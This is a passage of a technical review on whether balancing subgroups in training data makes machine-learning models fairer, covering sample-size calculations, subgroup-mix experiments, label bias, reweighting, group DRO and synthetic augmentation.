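The intervals in these results show only how much predictions would vary between samples, assuming the model includes the right predictors, so they can't settle whether to leave ethnicity out. Suppose that among patients with the same test results, 30% of Asian patients and 20% of White patients develop kidney injury. A model without ethnicity would predict about 20% for both. With enough data, the interval might run from 19% to 21%, which is narrow but excludes the Asian patients' true risk of 30%. Adding ethnicity would widen their interval but let the model learn the difference. If there is no real difference,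 adding ethnicity makes the predictions less certain without making them more accurate.

A larger sample also cannot correct biased records. If doctors miss kidney injury more often in one subgroup, more data would make the estimate of that subgroup's risk more precise, but the estimate would still be too low. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation does not cover every aspect of fairness, and that precise predictions do not necessarily lead to equal health.

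### Other kinds of model

The variance formula applies to ordinary logistic regression. For other models, *A general sample size framework* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation. A researcher creates a large artificial population based on existing data, draws a training sample of the planned size, trains the model, and measures how well it works for each subgroup in the population. Repeating this about 1,000 times shows how much the results depend on the sample.

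Riley and colleagues give an example in which models predict serious complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. With 75 women in the training sample, one type of regression had an average calibration slope of 0.93, close to the ideal of 1. But the slope ranged from −0.03 to 3.23 in the middle 95% of samples, so a researcher with one sample could easily get a useless model. With 456 women, the range was 0.73 to 1.45. Researchers can therefore require a high probability of reaching a target, which Riley and colleagues call *assurance*, rather than just a good average.

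Even with 456 women, predictions for some women ranged from almost 0% to almost 100% across samples. Riley and colleagues conclude that reliable predictions for individuals and for every subgroup may require the largest samples.

Few developers do such calculations. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of sample size on the quality and utility*, report that most healthcare AI studies give no reason for their sample size. Software could make the calculations easier. Shamsutdinova and colleagues built a package for simulations of this kind, but they list fairness measures as future work.

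### Finding a number for a particular model

No single minimum works for every model. In Asudeh and colleagues' experiment, the gains slowed after about 40 Hispanic women were in the training data. The skin-image network did much worse with fewer than about 820 images of older patients. The foot ulcer model has only three predictors, but it requires from 453 to 9,126 people, depending on the precision required.

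A developer can instead estimate the number for a particular model and purpose with a *learning curve*, which shows how error changes as the training data grows:

1. Set a target for each subgroup, such as a sensitivity of 85% for women over 75.
2. Collect a pilot sample that includes extra people from small subgroups, and set aside enough of them to test whether the model meets the target.
3. Train the model with different numbers of people from one subgroup while keeping everyone else's data the same. Then vary the amount of other people's data. Repeat each step with several random samples.
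4. Plot a curve for each subgroup and estimate a range for the number needed, using several curves that fit about equally well.
5. Collect more data in stages, and update the curves after each stage.

Training many models can take a lot of compute. Pan and colleagues avoid this by calculating which shares to increase from how clearly the model's internal features separate the classes and attributes. Their calculation shows how to change the mix, but not how many people are needed to reach a target.

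If the model's error on a subgroup falls as more of its members are added to the training data, the developer should recruit more of them. Giving more weight to existing members can make up for only part of the shortage. If the error falls just as much when the added data comes from other people, the developer can recruit whoever is easiest to reach. If neither kind of data helps, the developer should check the labels and look for missing predictors before paying for more records.

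## Does balancing the training data make a model fairer?

Balancing the training data makes some models fairer and leaves others almost unchanged. It helps most when a subgroup's data contains patterns that a model cannot learn from data about other people. It cannot correct wrong labels, faulty measurements or missing information. Most researchers who test this call a model fairer if its accuracy rises for the worse-served subgroup or the gap between subgroups shrinks. A few instead check whether the model's outputs follow stereotypes.

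### Eleven mixes of the same data

Alloula and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments on this question. They used chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lungs, skin images labelled for cancer, online comments labelled for toxicity, and handwritten digits that they coloured red or green. For each attribute, such as sex, they divided the data into two subgroups and built 11 training sets of equal size, in which one subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained models on each set and measured each subgroup's balanced accuracy, the average of the fractions of positive and negative cases that a model classifies correctly.

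They then fitted a straight line to the results. Its slope is the change in a subgroup's accuracy as its share goes from 0% to 100%. In the three real datasets the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14, or from no change to 14 percentage points. The table shows averages over both subgroups when they retrained the whole network:

| Data | Subgroups | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skin images | Source of the image | 12.9 points |
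| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 9.4 |
| Skin images | Trunk or limbs | 8.2 |
| Skin images | Men, women | 5.8 |
| Skin images | Under 50, over 50 | 4.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Front view, side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable scanner, fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Under 60, over 60 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Men, women | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White, non-White | −0.3 |
| Skin images | Two random groups | −1.0 |

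The last row shows roughly how large the noise is, since the mix of two random groups should make no difference. Sex mattered for the skin images but hardly at all for the chest X-rays, so a developer cannot assume that an attribute will matter in one dataset because it did in another. The amount of data may explain part of this difference, since the skin models had been trained on only 2,000 images before this stage and the X-ray models on about 33,000.

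The small effects are also less reassuring than they look, because in that earlier stage each model had already trained on a random sample of the same collection. A model whose later training set was 0% female had still trained on data from many women. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss changed up to ten times as steeply as when they retrained only the last layer of an existing model.

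### Three common explanations

Alloula and colleagues tested three common expectations about when more data helps a subgroup most, and none predicted sensitivity to the training mix in every dataset. The expectations were that more data helps most if the subgroup was rare in the original training data, if the model was doing badly on it, or if its positive and negative cases were very unequal in number. X-rays showing support devices, for example, were a small part of the original data, but increasing their share in later training sets brought almost no improvement on them.

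The explanations held in some datasets but not others, so testing them on only one could be misleading. A subgroup's initial accuracy correlated with its sensitivity at 0.93 in the comments and 0.52 in the chest X-rays, but only 0.06 in the skin images.

### How far apart the subgroups lie

Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on how the model represents images. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, before it gives an answer. Their X-ray network produces 1,024 numbers per image, and its last layer uses these to predict whether fluid is present. If sick women and sick men get similar numbers, a last layer trained to recognise sick men will recognise sick women too. If the numbers differ, the model needs training examples of both.

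They measured the difference with the *total variation distance*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For one of the numbers, divided into ranges, it is

distance = ½ × sum over ranges of |fraction of subgroup A − fraction of subgroup B|

Suppose the number is low for 20% of sick women, medium for 50% and high for 30%, and low for 30% of sick men, medium for 50% and high for 20%. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1), or 0.1. They compared only instances with the same true label, because otherwise a subgroup with more disease would look different for that reason alone.

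The clearest example is the coloured digits, which the model classified as odd or even, a task for which colour is irrelevant. Its representations of red and green digits were about as similar as those of two random groups, and accuracy on red digits hardly depended on how many were in the training set. Its representations of digits above and below five were about twice as far apart, and accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share fell. The two pairs of subgroups were equally common, equally easy for the original model and equally balanced between odd and even, so none of the three common explanations could account for the difference.

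In the real datasets, too, the mix mattered more for subgroups that were further apart. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when Alloula and colleagues retrained the whole network or trained from scratch. When they forced the subgroups closer together during the original training on chest X-rays, the average change in accuracy across mixes fell from 1.0 point to zero, which suggests that the separation helps cause the sensitivity. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so this is not a good way to make a model fairer.

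### What the theorem guarantees

Alloula and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the mix can matter. Take two models that share the same fixed representation and differ only in the last layer, because their training sets had different mixes of subgroups. Test both on the same population, with a yes-or-no label. If the distance between the subgroups is at most ε for each label, then

change in a subgroup's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

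If, among people with the same label, a subgroup's representations differ from everyone's by at most ε, then each model's accuracy for the subgroup is within ε of its overall accuracy. The subgroup's accuracy can therefore differ between two models by at most 2ε plus the difference between their overall accuracies. If ε is 0.03 and the overall accuracies are 80% and 79%, changing the mix of subgroups in the training data could not alter a subgroup's accuracy by more than 7 percentage points.

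The theorem guarantees that subgroups close together in the representation cannot be very sensitive to the mix of training data, but subgroups far apart may or may not be. The limit it sets is also loose, usually somewhere below 25 percentage points, while the actual changes from retraining the last layer were 2 points or less. The theorem also concerns all the numbers in the representation together, whereas the researchers measured each number separately and took the average. Two subgroups can look alike on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine, so a low average does not strictly guarantee low sensitivity. The measured distance is therefore more useful as a predictor, which the correlations support, than as a proof about a particular model.

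### Two radiology models

Alloula and colleagues ran the practical test on CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, two *foundation models* (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), each trained on more than a million images. They measured the distances first. X-rays taken from different views or with different procedures were furthest apart, followed by X-rays of patients who differed in age, then ethnicity, then sex. They predicted that balance would matter in the same order.

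They then trained a new last layer on 16,000 chest X-rays with different mixes of subgroups. Balancing by view or procedure raised the average accuracy of the subgroups by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect. If its images resemble those in the study, a hospital adapting such a model could therefore gain more from adding side views than from equalising the numbers of men and women.

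Alloula and colleagues studied only yes-or-no tasks with two subgroups at a time, and most of the effects were modest. They replaced some people in the data with others and did not test what happens when a dataset grows. Their method indicates which attributes deserve attention, but you can't use it to choose a ratio such as 35% women to 65% men. It also needs enough people from each subgroup, because small samples make the distance between subgroups look too large. In the skin images, even randomly chosen groups had a distance above 0.25.

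### Men, women and chest X-rays

The weak effect of sex in these X-rays seems to conflict with the experiments by Larrazabal and colleagues, in which models trained on one sex did worse on the other. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues had already re-examined the same two X-ray collections in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023). They trained models on datasets that were 0%, 50% and 100% women, and used one image per patient because some patients had more than 100.

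The ratio of men to women in the training data affected performance, strongly for some diseases, but did not explain the gaps between men and women. For pneumothorax in the NIH collection, models performed better on men even when trained only on images of women. In the other collection, CheXpert, models performed better on women for the same disease.

One proposed explanation was that breast tissue hides part of the lungs. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, and the gap remained. They also trained models on each collection and tested them on the other. A large gap for pneumothorax appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the model was trained on. A fixed difference between male and female bodies should have produced similar gaps in both collections, so something about the NIH data is a more likely cause.

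Wrong labels are one possible cause, since Weng and colleagues found signs that many images labelled "no finding" do show disease. Another is whether patients had already been treated when the image was taken. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models were more likely to miss a pneumothorax if the image showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. If one sex has more images from before treatment, the model will miss more cases in that sex, and training on equal numbers of men and women would not change this.

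### Removing a subgroup and changing its labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the effects of wrong labels and missing people on seven datasets. In some runs, they removed part or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In others, they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative, for example by recording high-earning women as low earners. They did not change the test data.

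The table gives the gap in true positive rate between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points. It leaves out a dataset that describes communities rather than people.

| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Original data | Whole group removed | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| High income, unmarried people | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
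| No reoffending, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, non-White people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Good credit risk, people of 25 or under | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest disease, women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin condition, people with very dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much damage as removing every woman. Removing 80% of the women raised the gap only from 8 to 9 points, so nearly all the harm came from removing the remaining 20%. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise underrepresentation in training data and pay too little attention to labels.

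Mislabelling did the most damage where group membership could be inferred from the rest of the record. For example, a person's sex can often be inferred from occupation and family role. A model can then learn to predict low incomes for people with typically female records, including women whose incomes are high. Where group membership was harder to infer, as in the employment data, the false pattern was harder to learn and the gap grew less.

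Representation may matter more than these results suggest. The models did not receive sex, race or age as an input, which limited what they could learn about a group from its own data. The gap for young borrowers varied so much between repetitions (a standard deviation of 13 points) that the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers' "unbiased" test data was also a random sample of the original dataset, so it kept any errors in the original labels.

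They also report that when a fifth of the positive labels are wrong, it may be better to leave a group out altogether. The evidence for this is thin, because leaving the group out clearly narrowed the gap only for unmarried people, and it also narrowed the gap for them when the labels had not been altered.

*Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a shorter version of the study, recommends keeping scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing. This is sensible if there is too little data for both training and testing, since a precise test can require more than a thousand people from one subgroup.

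### Balance and stereotypes

A model can be equally accurate for men and women and still associate women with kitchens. Wang, Zhao and colleagues studied such associations in an early and influential paper, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018). They trained image networks of that period to recognise objects or activities, then trained a second program to guess from a network's outputs alone whether an image showed a man or a woman. Random guessing would be right half the time.

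For activities, the second program identified gender correctly 76.9% of the time. The figure would have been 56.5% if the network had made the same number of errors at random. The gap of about 20 points shows that the network's outputs revealed more about gender than necessary. The researchers then balanced the data so that each activity had as many men as women, but the gap remained, at about 22 points (74.8% versus 53.2%).

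Wang and colleagues think unlabelled things in the images were the cause. Even if as many men as women are cooking, children may appear more often in images of women. A network that associates children with cooking will then predict cooking more often for women. Nobody can balance a dataset for every such detail. Part of the excess may also come from the measure, because the second program received the network's detailed scores but only yes-or-no labels for the comparison.

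Later work on much larger datasets found more benefit from balancing. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (*CLIP the Bias*, 2024) trained more than 150 models to match images with text, most of them on a billion image-text pairs. They balanced the data by dropping about 10% of the pairs, so that each gender was equally common and gender was unrelated to occupation.

In one test, models had to choose whether a picture of a man or a picture of a woman showed, for example, a nurse. For the most skewed occupation, a model trained on the original data chose the same gender about 69% of the time. Training on balanced data reduced this to 65%, compared with the 50% that would mean no association. The balanced model was also slightly better at recognising objects. In other runs, balancing removed many pictures of people, which made models worse at finding the right caption for an image.

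The timing of the balanced data also mattered. Some models tended to favour "man" over "woman" for images that gave no hint of gender, and using balanced data in the last tenth of training largely corrected this. The models' associations between gender and occupation weakened only gradually, in proportion to the time spent training on balanced data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but is not enough alone.

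### Where the extra people come from

In these experiments, researchers could draw every instance from one collection. But a hospital that wants more Black patients in its training data usually has to get their records from other hospitals, which may have different equipment, treatments and death rates.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. The change in an ethnic group's share of the training data had no statistically significant relationship with the change in accuracy for that group. At one hospital, adding patients from any other hospital improved accuracy for White and Black patients but lowered it for patients in the "other" category. Neither adding only patients from the target group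 nor choosing hospitals whose patients seemed most similar was more reliable.

Each test used only 400 patients, so the results for small groups were probably noisy, and a weak benefit could have gone unnoticed. The safest conclusion is that a larger share for a group does not guarantee an improvement when the data comes from elsewhere. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining new data with an adjustment that matches predicted risks to the rates observed in each group.

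Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, compared two ways of building training data with the same mix of intensive-care patients. When they drew patients from the whole collection, raising a group's share helped that group or did it no harm. When they could only choose which hospitals to include, raising a group's share beyond its share of the test data sometimes made the model worse for everybody. This is probably because few hospitals have many patients from the group, so the training data ends up reflecting those hospitals.

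Direct sampling did not always close the gaps either. Some mix of ages made the model work equally well for young and old patients, but no mix did so for the two sexes or for the ethnic groups. In US income data, changing the mix had little effect except when a group made up almost none or almost all of the data. Borza and colleagues found that using more and deeper decision trees reduced the gaps between men and women in that data and usually raised accuracy too. The simpler models apparently could not learn some of the patterns, however many women were in the data.

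They offer a formula for why equal numbers can produce unequal results. For a simple model that compares one measurement with a cut-off, the expected gap in error between groups 0 and 1 is

gap = √(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

where n is a group's number of training instances and σ is how noisy its labels are. The gap is zero when n₀/n₁ = σ₀²/σ₁². If one group's labels are twice as noisy, it needs four times as many instances, so a balanced dataset would favour the other group. The formula covers only the error that comes from having too little data. Noisy labels also cause mistakes that no amount of data removes, so the real gap could remain even at the recommended ratio.

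### What larger numbers cannot repair

A dataset's labels may measure the wrong thing for everyone. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

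Suppose a health system spends $10,000 a year per White patient and $7,000 per equally ill Black patient. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the Black patients lower. Training on ten times as many Black patients would only make the $7,000 estimate more precise. The remedy is to predict something closer to need, such as the number of active illnesses.

Instruments can introduce errors too. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and it tends to read too high for people with darker skin. If a patient's true level is 88% and the device shows 91%, the patient looks healthier in the data than in reality. Balancing the dataset by adding more dark-skinned patients would add more of these wrong readings. The extra data helps if it includes an accurate blood test for comparison, because a model can then learn how far off the device is.

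Some tasks are also harder for some groups even with correct labels and good instruments. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of breast density, which varies between groups of women. Dense tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so dense tissue can hide a tumour. Once a model has learned to use all the information in a mammogram, more mammograms of dense breasts will not help, but an ultrasound scan might.

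However, developers can easily be too quick to blame a performance gap on the task's difficulty. Breast shadows seemed a plausible reason for worse results on women's chest X-rays, but the gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped them out. A developer who says a task is simply harder for one group should show that better labels, other measurements and a more capable model do not close the gap.

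### When balance is worth paying for

The case for recruiting more people is strongest when a subgroup is almost absent from the training data. In several of these experiments, most of the harm came from having few or no members of the subgroup, and going from a moderate share to an equal one helped little. A developer whose dataset is 1% older women will usually gain more by reaching 10% than one whose dataset is 40% older women will gain by reaching 50%.

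The developer should also look for evidence that the subgroup's own data matters. A large distance between subgroups inside an existing model is a first sign that is quick to check, and a learning curve for the subgroup is stronger evidence. Before looking for either, the developer should check the labels, since new records with the same faults could leave the gap as it is or widen it. Balancing a dataset by discarding data can also reduce accuracy, a loss that recruiting new people avoids. Wang and colleagues' balanced set of object images had about 6,000 images instead of 23,000, and the network trained on it was less accurate.

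More training data can help a small group even when accuracy barely changes for the broad group that contains it, so a flat result for the broad group doesn't justify neglecting the smaller ones. Suppose one ethnic group makes up 5% of the non-White patients in a test, and training on more of its members would raise accuracy for that group by 20 points. Accuracy for non-White patients as a whole would rise by only one point (0.05 × 20), which is hard to tell from noise. Alloula and colleagues make the same point about their own comparison of White and non-White patients, and warn that people could misuse their findings to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups. Ceccon and colleagues also urge readers not to treat their results as a reason to give up on inclusion. The distance inside the model is also least reliable for the smallest groups, so a developer may have to recruit more of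 their members to find out whether the mix matters.

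## Can an unbalanced dataset be repaired without new people?

Recruiting more people is slow and expensive, so researchers often try to repair an unbalanced dataset with the people it already includes. They can give some people more weight, discard or repeat records, train a model to focus on the subgroup it serves worst, or generate artificial people. These repairs can make better use of the data, but they add no real members of the subgroup, so n_g, the number of such members in Rolf and colleagues' formula for how error falls with training data, stays the same.

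### Weighting people to match the population

Suppose a survey includes 900 men and 100 women, but half the population is female. A plain average would mostly reflect the men. With *reweighting*, a researcher gives each man a weight of 5/9 and each woman a weight of 5, so that each sex has a total weight of 500, and then takes the weighted average.

This makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on 100 women. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted, independent people who would give the same precision. Software such as *weightflow* (2026) calculates it with a formula by Leslie Kish:

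n_eff = (sum of w)² / sum of w²

Here w is a person's weight. The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 900 × (5/9)² + 100 × 5², or about 2,778. The survey is therefore worth 1,000² / 2,778, or 360 people. The loss grows quickly as the smaller group shrinks:

| Women among 1,000 people | Weight of each woman | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1.7 | 840 |
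| 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 20 | 25 | 78 |

According to *balance* (2023), which describes another weighting package, the formula assumes that weights are unrelated to the answers. The real loss can therefore be larger or smaller. Because every woman has the same weight, weighting doesn't change an estimate for women alone, which still depends on 100 people.

Reweighting can be worth its drawbacks when a dataset is large and skewed. UK Biobank, a health study, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. Only 4.4% of participants said their health was poor, compared with 9.3% of similar people in the census. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) estimates each participant's chance of taking part from characteristics the census also records, such as age, education and housing. It then weights participants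 in inverse proportion to that chance, so a person with a 2% chance counts five times as much as one with a 10% chance.

Weighting raised the estimate of poor health to 8.5%. On average, it also removed 87% of the error in relationships between characteristics, such as age and health. In the raw data, people born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger people to report poor health, while the census showed the opposite. When van Alten and colleagues rebuilt the weights without the two characteristics they were comparing, weighting removed about 69% of the error, which is a better guide to how well it works for things the census does not record. Weighting reduced the effective sample size from 491,000 people to about 157,000, or 32% of the original.

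### When the few members are unusual

Weighting can correct the share of women in a survey, but not a bias in which women took part. Suppose a population is half women, and 40% of men and 60% of women would answer yes to a question, so the true average is 50%. A survey reaches 900 men, 40% of whom answer yes, and 100 women, 80% of whom answer yes. The unweighted average is 44%. Weighting men and women equally raises it to 60%, which increases the error from 6 percentage points to 10.

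Kish's formula would still give an effective sample size of 360, because it measures only the loss of precision. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses a measure that also accounts for bias, the size of a simple random sample that would have the same average squared error. If the women who join this survey always differ from other women by this much, the effective sample size of its 1,000 people is about 24 by that measure.

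Weighting can give one person a large influence on the results. *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* (Gelman, 2016) describes a 2016 US election poll by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times that included a 19-year-old Black man from Illinois who supported Donald Trump. The poll had few young Black men, so his weight was sometimes 30 times the average. In a panel of about 3,000, that is 1% of the total weight. If everyone else had equal weights, his weight alone would reduce the effective sample size to about 2,340.

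His participation could improve Trump's margin by one percentage point, according to New York Times figures in FlowingData's *how one man shifts national polls* (2016). It was also enough to put Trump's support among Black voters in double digits. The Los Angeles Times, which ran the poll, thought the overall effect was often smaller. Its article *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages* (2016) reports that another young Black man with a large weight supported Hillary Clinton and pushed the results the other way when he took part.

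Pollsters can cap large weights, but the poll would then undercount young Black men. Arie Kapteyn, who directed the centre behind the poll, defended the decision not to cap them and noted that the confidence interval for Black voters was about 30 percentage points wide. Gelman recommends using a regression to predict the vote of each kind of person, partly from the answers of similar people, and then averaging the predictions, weighted by each group's share of the population. This limits the influence of any one respondent, but the result is still wrong if people who join the panel favour one candidate more than other people of the same age, sex, race and education do.

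### Discarding and repeating records

Discarding people to balance a dataset wastes data when the goal is to estimate an average. Cutting the 900 men to 100 would leave 200 people, while weighting keeps the equivalent of 360. But discarding can work well for training a model, because it can remove a misleading pattern that holds for most of the data.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested this on four datasets. One has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the model has to tell whether each person is blond. Only 1,387 show blond men, so a model can do well on average by assuming that men are not blond. The researchers divided the photographs into four groups by sex and hair colour and measured *worst-group accuracy*, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

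They tried discarding photographs at random until every group was the same size as the smallest, which left about 5,500 photographs, or 3% of the data. They also tried *resampling*, which draws from every group equally often and so repeats members of small groups. The last row of the table shows a more complicated method that focuses on the group with the highest loss.

| Worst-group accuracy | Celebrity photos | Online comments | Sentence pairs | Bird photos |
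|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% | 85.5% |
| Discarding | 85.6% | 71.8% | 68.9% | 89.1% |
| Resampling | 84.3% | 72.0% | 69.6% | 87.6% |
| Worst-group training | 86.9% | 69.9% | 78.0% | 87.1% |

Discarding records did about as well as the more complicated method on three of the four datasets, and each pass through the data took about 5 minutes instead of 39. However, discarding records to balance only the answers, such as blond and not blond, gave a lower average (69.6%) than ordinary training (73.5%). A likely reason is that balancing this way can remove most of a rare group.

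All of these methods need some group labels. Developers usually try many settings and keep the one that works best on separate data. Choosing by worst-group accuracy requires group labels for that data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

Discarding is also impractical if a group is tiny. Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, trained models to outline the heart on scans from 4,221 White people and 15 Black people, a deliberately extreme mix. Equal numbers would have left 30 people. They instead repeated the scans of Black people until both groups were equally common in training, so each Black person's scans appeared about 280 times as often as a White person's. The table shows how well the models' outlines overlapped with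 experts' outlines, where 1 is perfect, in a test on 469 White and 223 Black people:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Repeating | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Weighting the loss | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Worst-group training | 0.893 | 0.865 |

Repeating Black people's records almost closed the gap, while giving them more weight widened it, although both methods give Black people the same total influence. One plausible reason is that models learn from small batches of records. With weighting, most batches would contain only White people and barely change the model, while an occasional batch with a Black person would change it sharply.

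The benefit did not carry over to 84 patients at a London hospital. The gap there was only 0.007 with ordinary training and 0.012 with repeating, and neither was statistically significant, so there may have been nothing to repair. Cropping the scans helped more. Earlier research had traced much of the gap to areas outside the heart. At the hospital, cropping raised the scores from 0.886 to 0.917 for White patients and from 0.879 to 0.903 for Black patients. Combining cropping with repeating raised them to 0.928 and 0.920.

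### Training for the worst-served group

Instead of minimising the average loss over everyone in the dataset, *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, looks for the model with

the smallest value of: maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)

During training, the method gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses. If a minority has a loss of 0.9 and the majority 0.2, the minority's weight grows, and training concentrates on the minority until its loss falls or another group's becomes higher.

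Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO can fail completely with large neural networks. These networks can memorise their training data, which brings every group's loss close to zero and leaves the method with no worst group to focus on. On the celebrity photographs, networks trained with and without group DRO correctly classified nearly all the training photographs in every group, but both had a worst-group accuracy of only 41.1% on new photographs.

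The remedy is to prevent memorisation, for example by stopping training early. With early stopping, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.3%, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training. Its average accuracy was 91.8%, about three points lower than that of ordinary training.

Much of that advantage disappears when ordinary training is tuned better. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings for ordinary training by worst-group accuracy too, and it reached 79.7% on the same task, only about seven points below group DRO. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large comparison in which reweighting was no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. The researchers who ran that comparison argued that earlier studies had not tuned ordinary training enough.

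Another problem is that a low loss on a small group's training examples may not mean a low loss on new ones. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with bird photographs, accuracy for the smallest group, which had 56 training examples, was 15.4 points lower on new photographs than on training photographs, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. They suggest adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. This term is larger for smaller groups, so training gives them more weight.

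The method can also go wrong if many of a group's labels are incorrect. That group's loss may then stay high whatever the model learns, so training will keep concentrating on it and the model will do worse on the other groups.

### Newer comparisons

No method was clearly best in tests from 2025 and 2026. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) introduces a method that weights individual records instead of whole groups. The method outperformed group DRO while using fewer group labels, and its worst-group accuracy was on average 1.0 point higher than that of a simpler method that retrains only a network's last layer. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO generally did better than last-layer retraining but took longer. On one artificial dataset, group DRO corrected about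 half of the minority examples that the model had previously got wrong, but accuracy fell for the majority.

Like survey weights, these methods depend on the few minority members in the training data being typical of their group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested what happens when the minority at test time differs from the minority in training. One method that had done very well on the original celebrity photographs lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method held up better, but it was designed for such changes.

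The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of method. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built training sets in which a model could take a misleading shortcut. One set contained chest X-rays in which patients with a pacemaker usually had fluid around the lungs and patients without one usually did not. This pattern held for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other, but it did not hold in the test data. Ordinary models learned the shortcut, and their accuracy differed between the sexes.

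The obvious response is to treat men and women as the groups. The table shows the results, averaged over four datasets and two methods, resampling and group DRO. In the other datasets, different attributes played the roles of sex and pacemakers.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-served sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 |
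| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |
| Pacemaker and disease | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| Pacemaker, disease and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 |

Grouping by sex was no better than grouping at random. The two sexes were already equally common in the training data, so balancing them could not weaken the shortcut. Grouping by pacemaker and disease weakened it, which narrowed the gap between men and women. Results got worse when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but they were still better than with ordinary training.

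Developers rarely know the cause of a gap this precisely. Alloula and colleagues advise them to study a model's errors before balancing any groups, because a gap between two groups is not enough reason to balance them.

### Artificial people

A developer can also add artificial members of a small subgroup. Chameleon, the system by Erfanian and colleagues, does this for photographs:

1. It searches for groups below a chosen minimum and calculates which kinds of people to add.
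2. It picks a real photograph as a guide, usually of someone from a different group, and masks the person in it.
3. An image generator, DALL·E 2, fills the masked area with a person from the group that needs more members.
4. Software rejects the result if it is too unlike the photographs in the dataset.
5. Human judges look at the rest, and the system rejects images that they find unrealistic significantly more often than real photographs.

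Erfanian and colleagues tried it on 756 photographs, with a minimum of 100 per racial group. Three groups fell below the minimum. The system generated 307 images for $4.91, and 231 passed both checks. The researchers then trained a network to classify people's race, with and without the added images, and tested it only on real photographs.

| | Real photographs | Artificial ones added | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
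|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 | 60 | 22% | 56% |
| Hispanic | 19 | 81 | 17% | 36% |
| Middle Eastern | 10 | 90 | 0% | 41% |
| Everyone | 756 | 231 | 75% | 75% |

The true cases here are the members of each group. The improvements are large, but overall precision, the fraction of the network's answers that were right, fell from 81% to 70%. The results for the smallest groups are probably very uncertain, since the dataset had only ten photographs of Middle Eastern people. Erfanian and colleagues did not compare adding artificial images with repeating the real ones, so part of the benefit may have come from balance alone.

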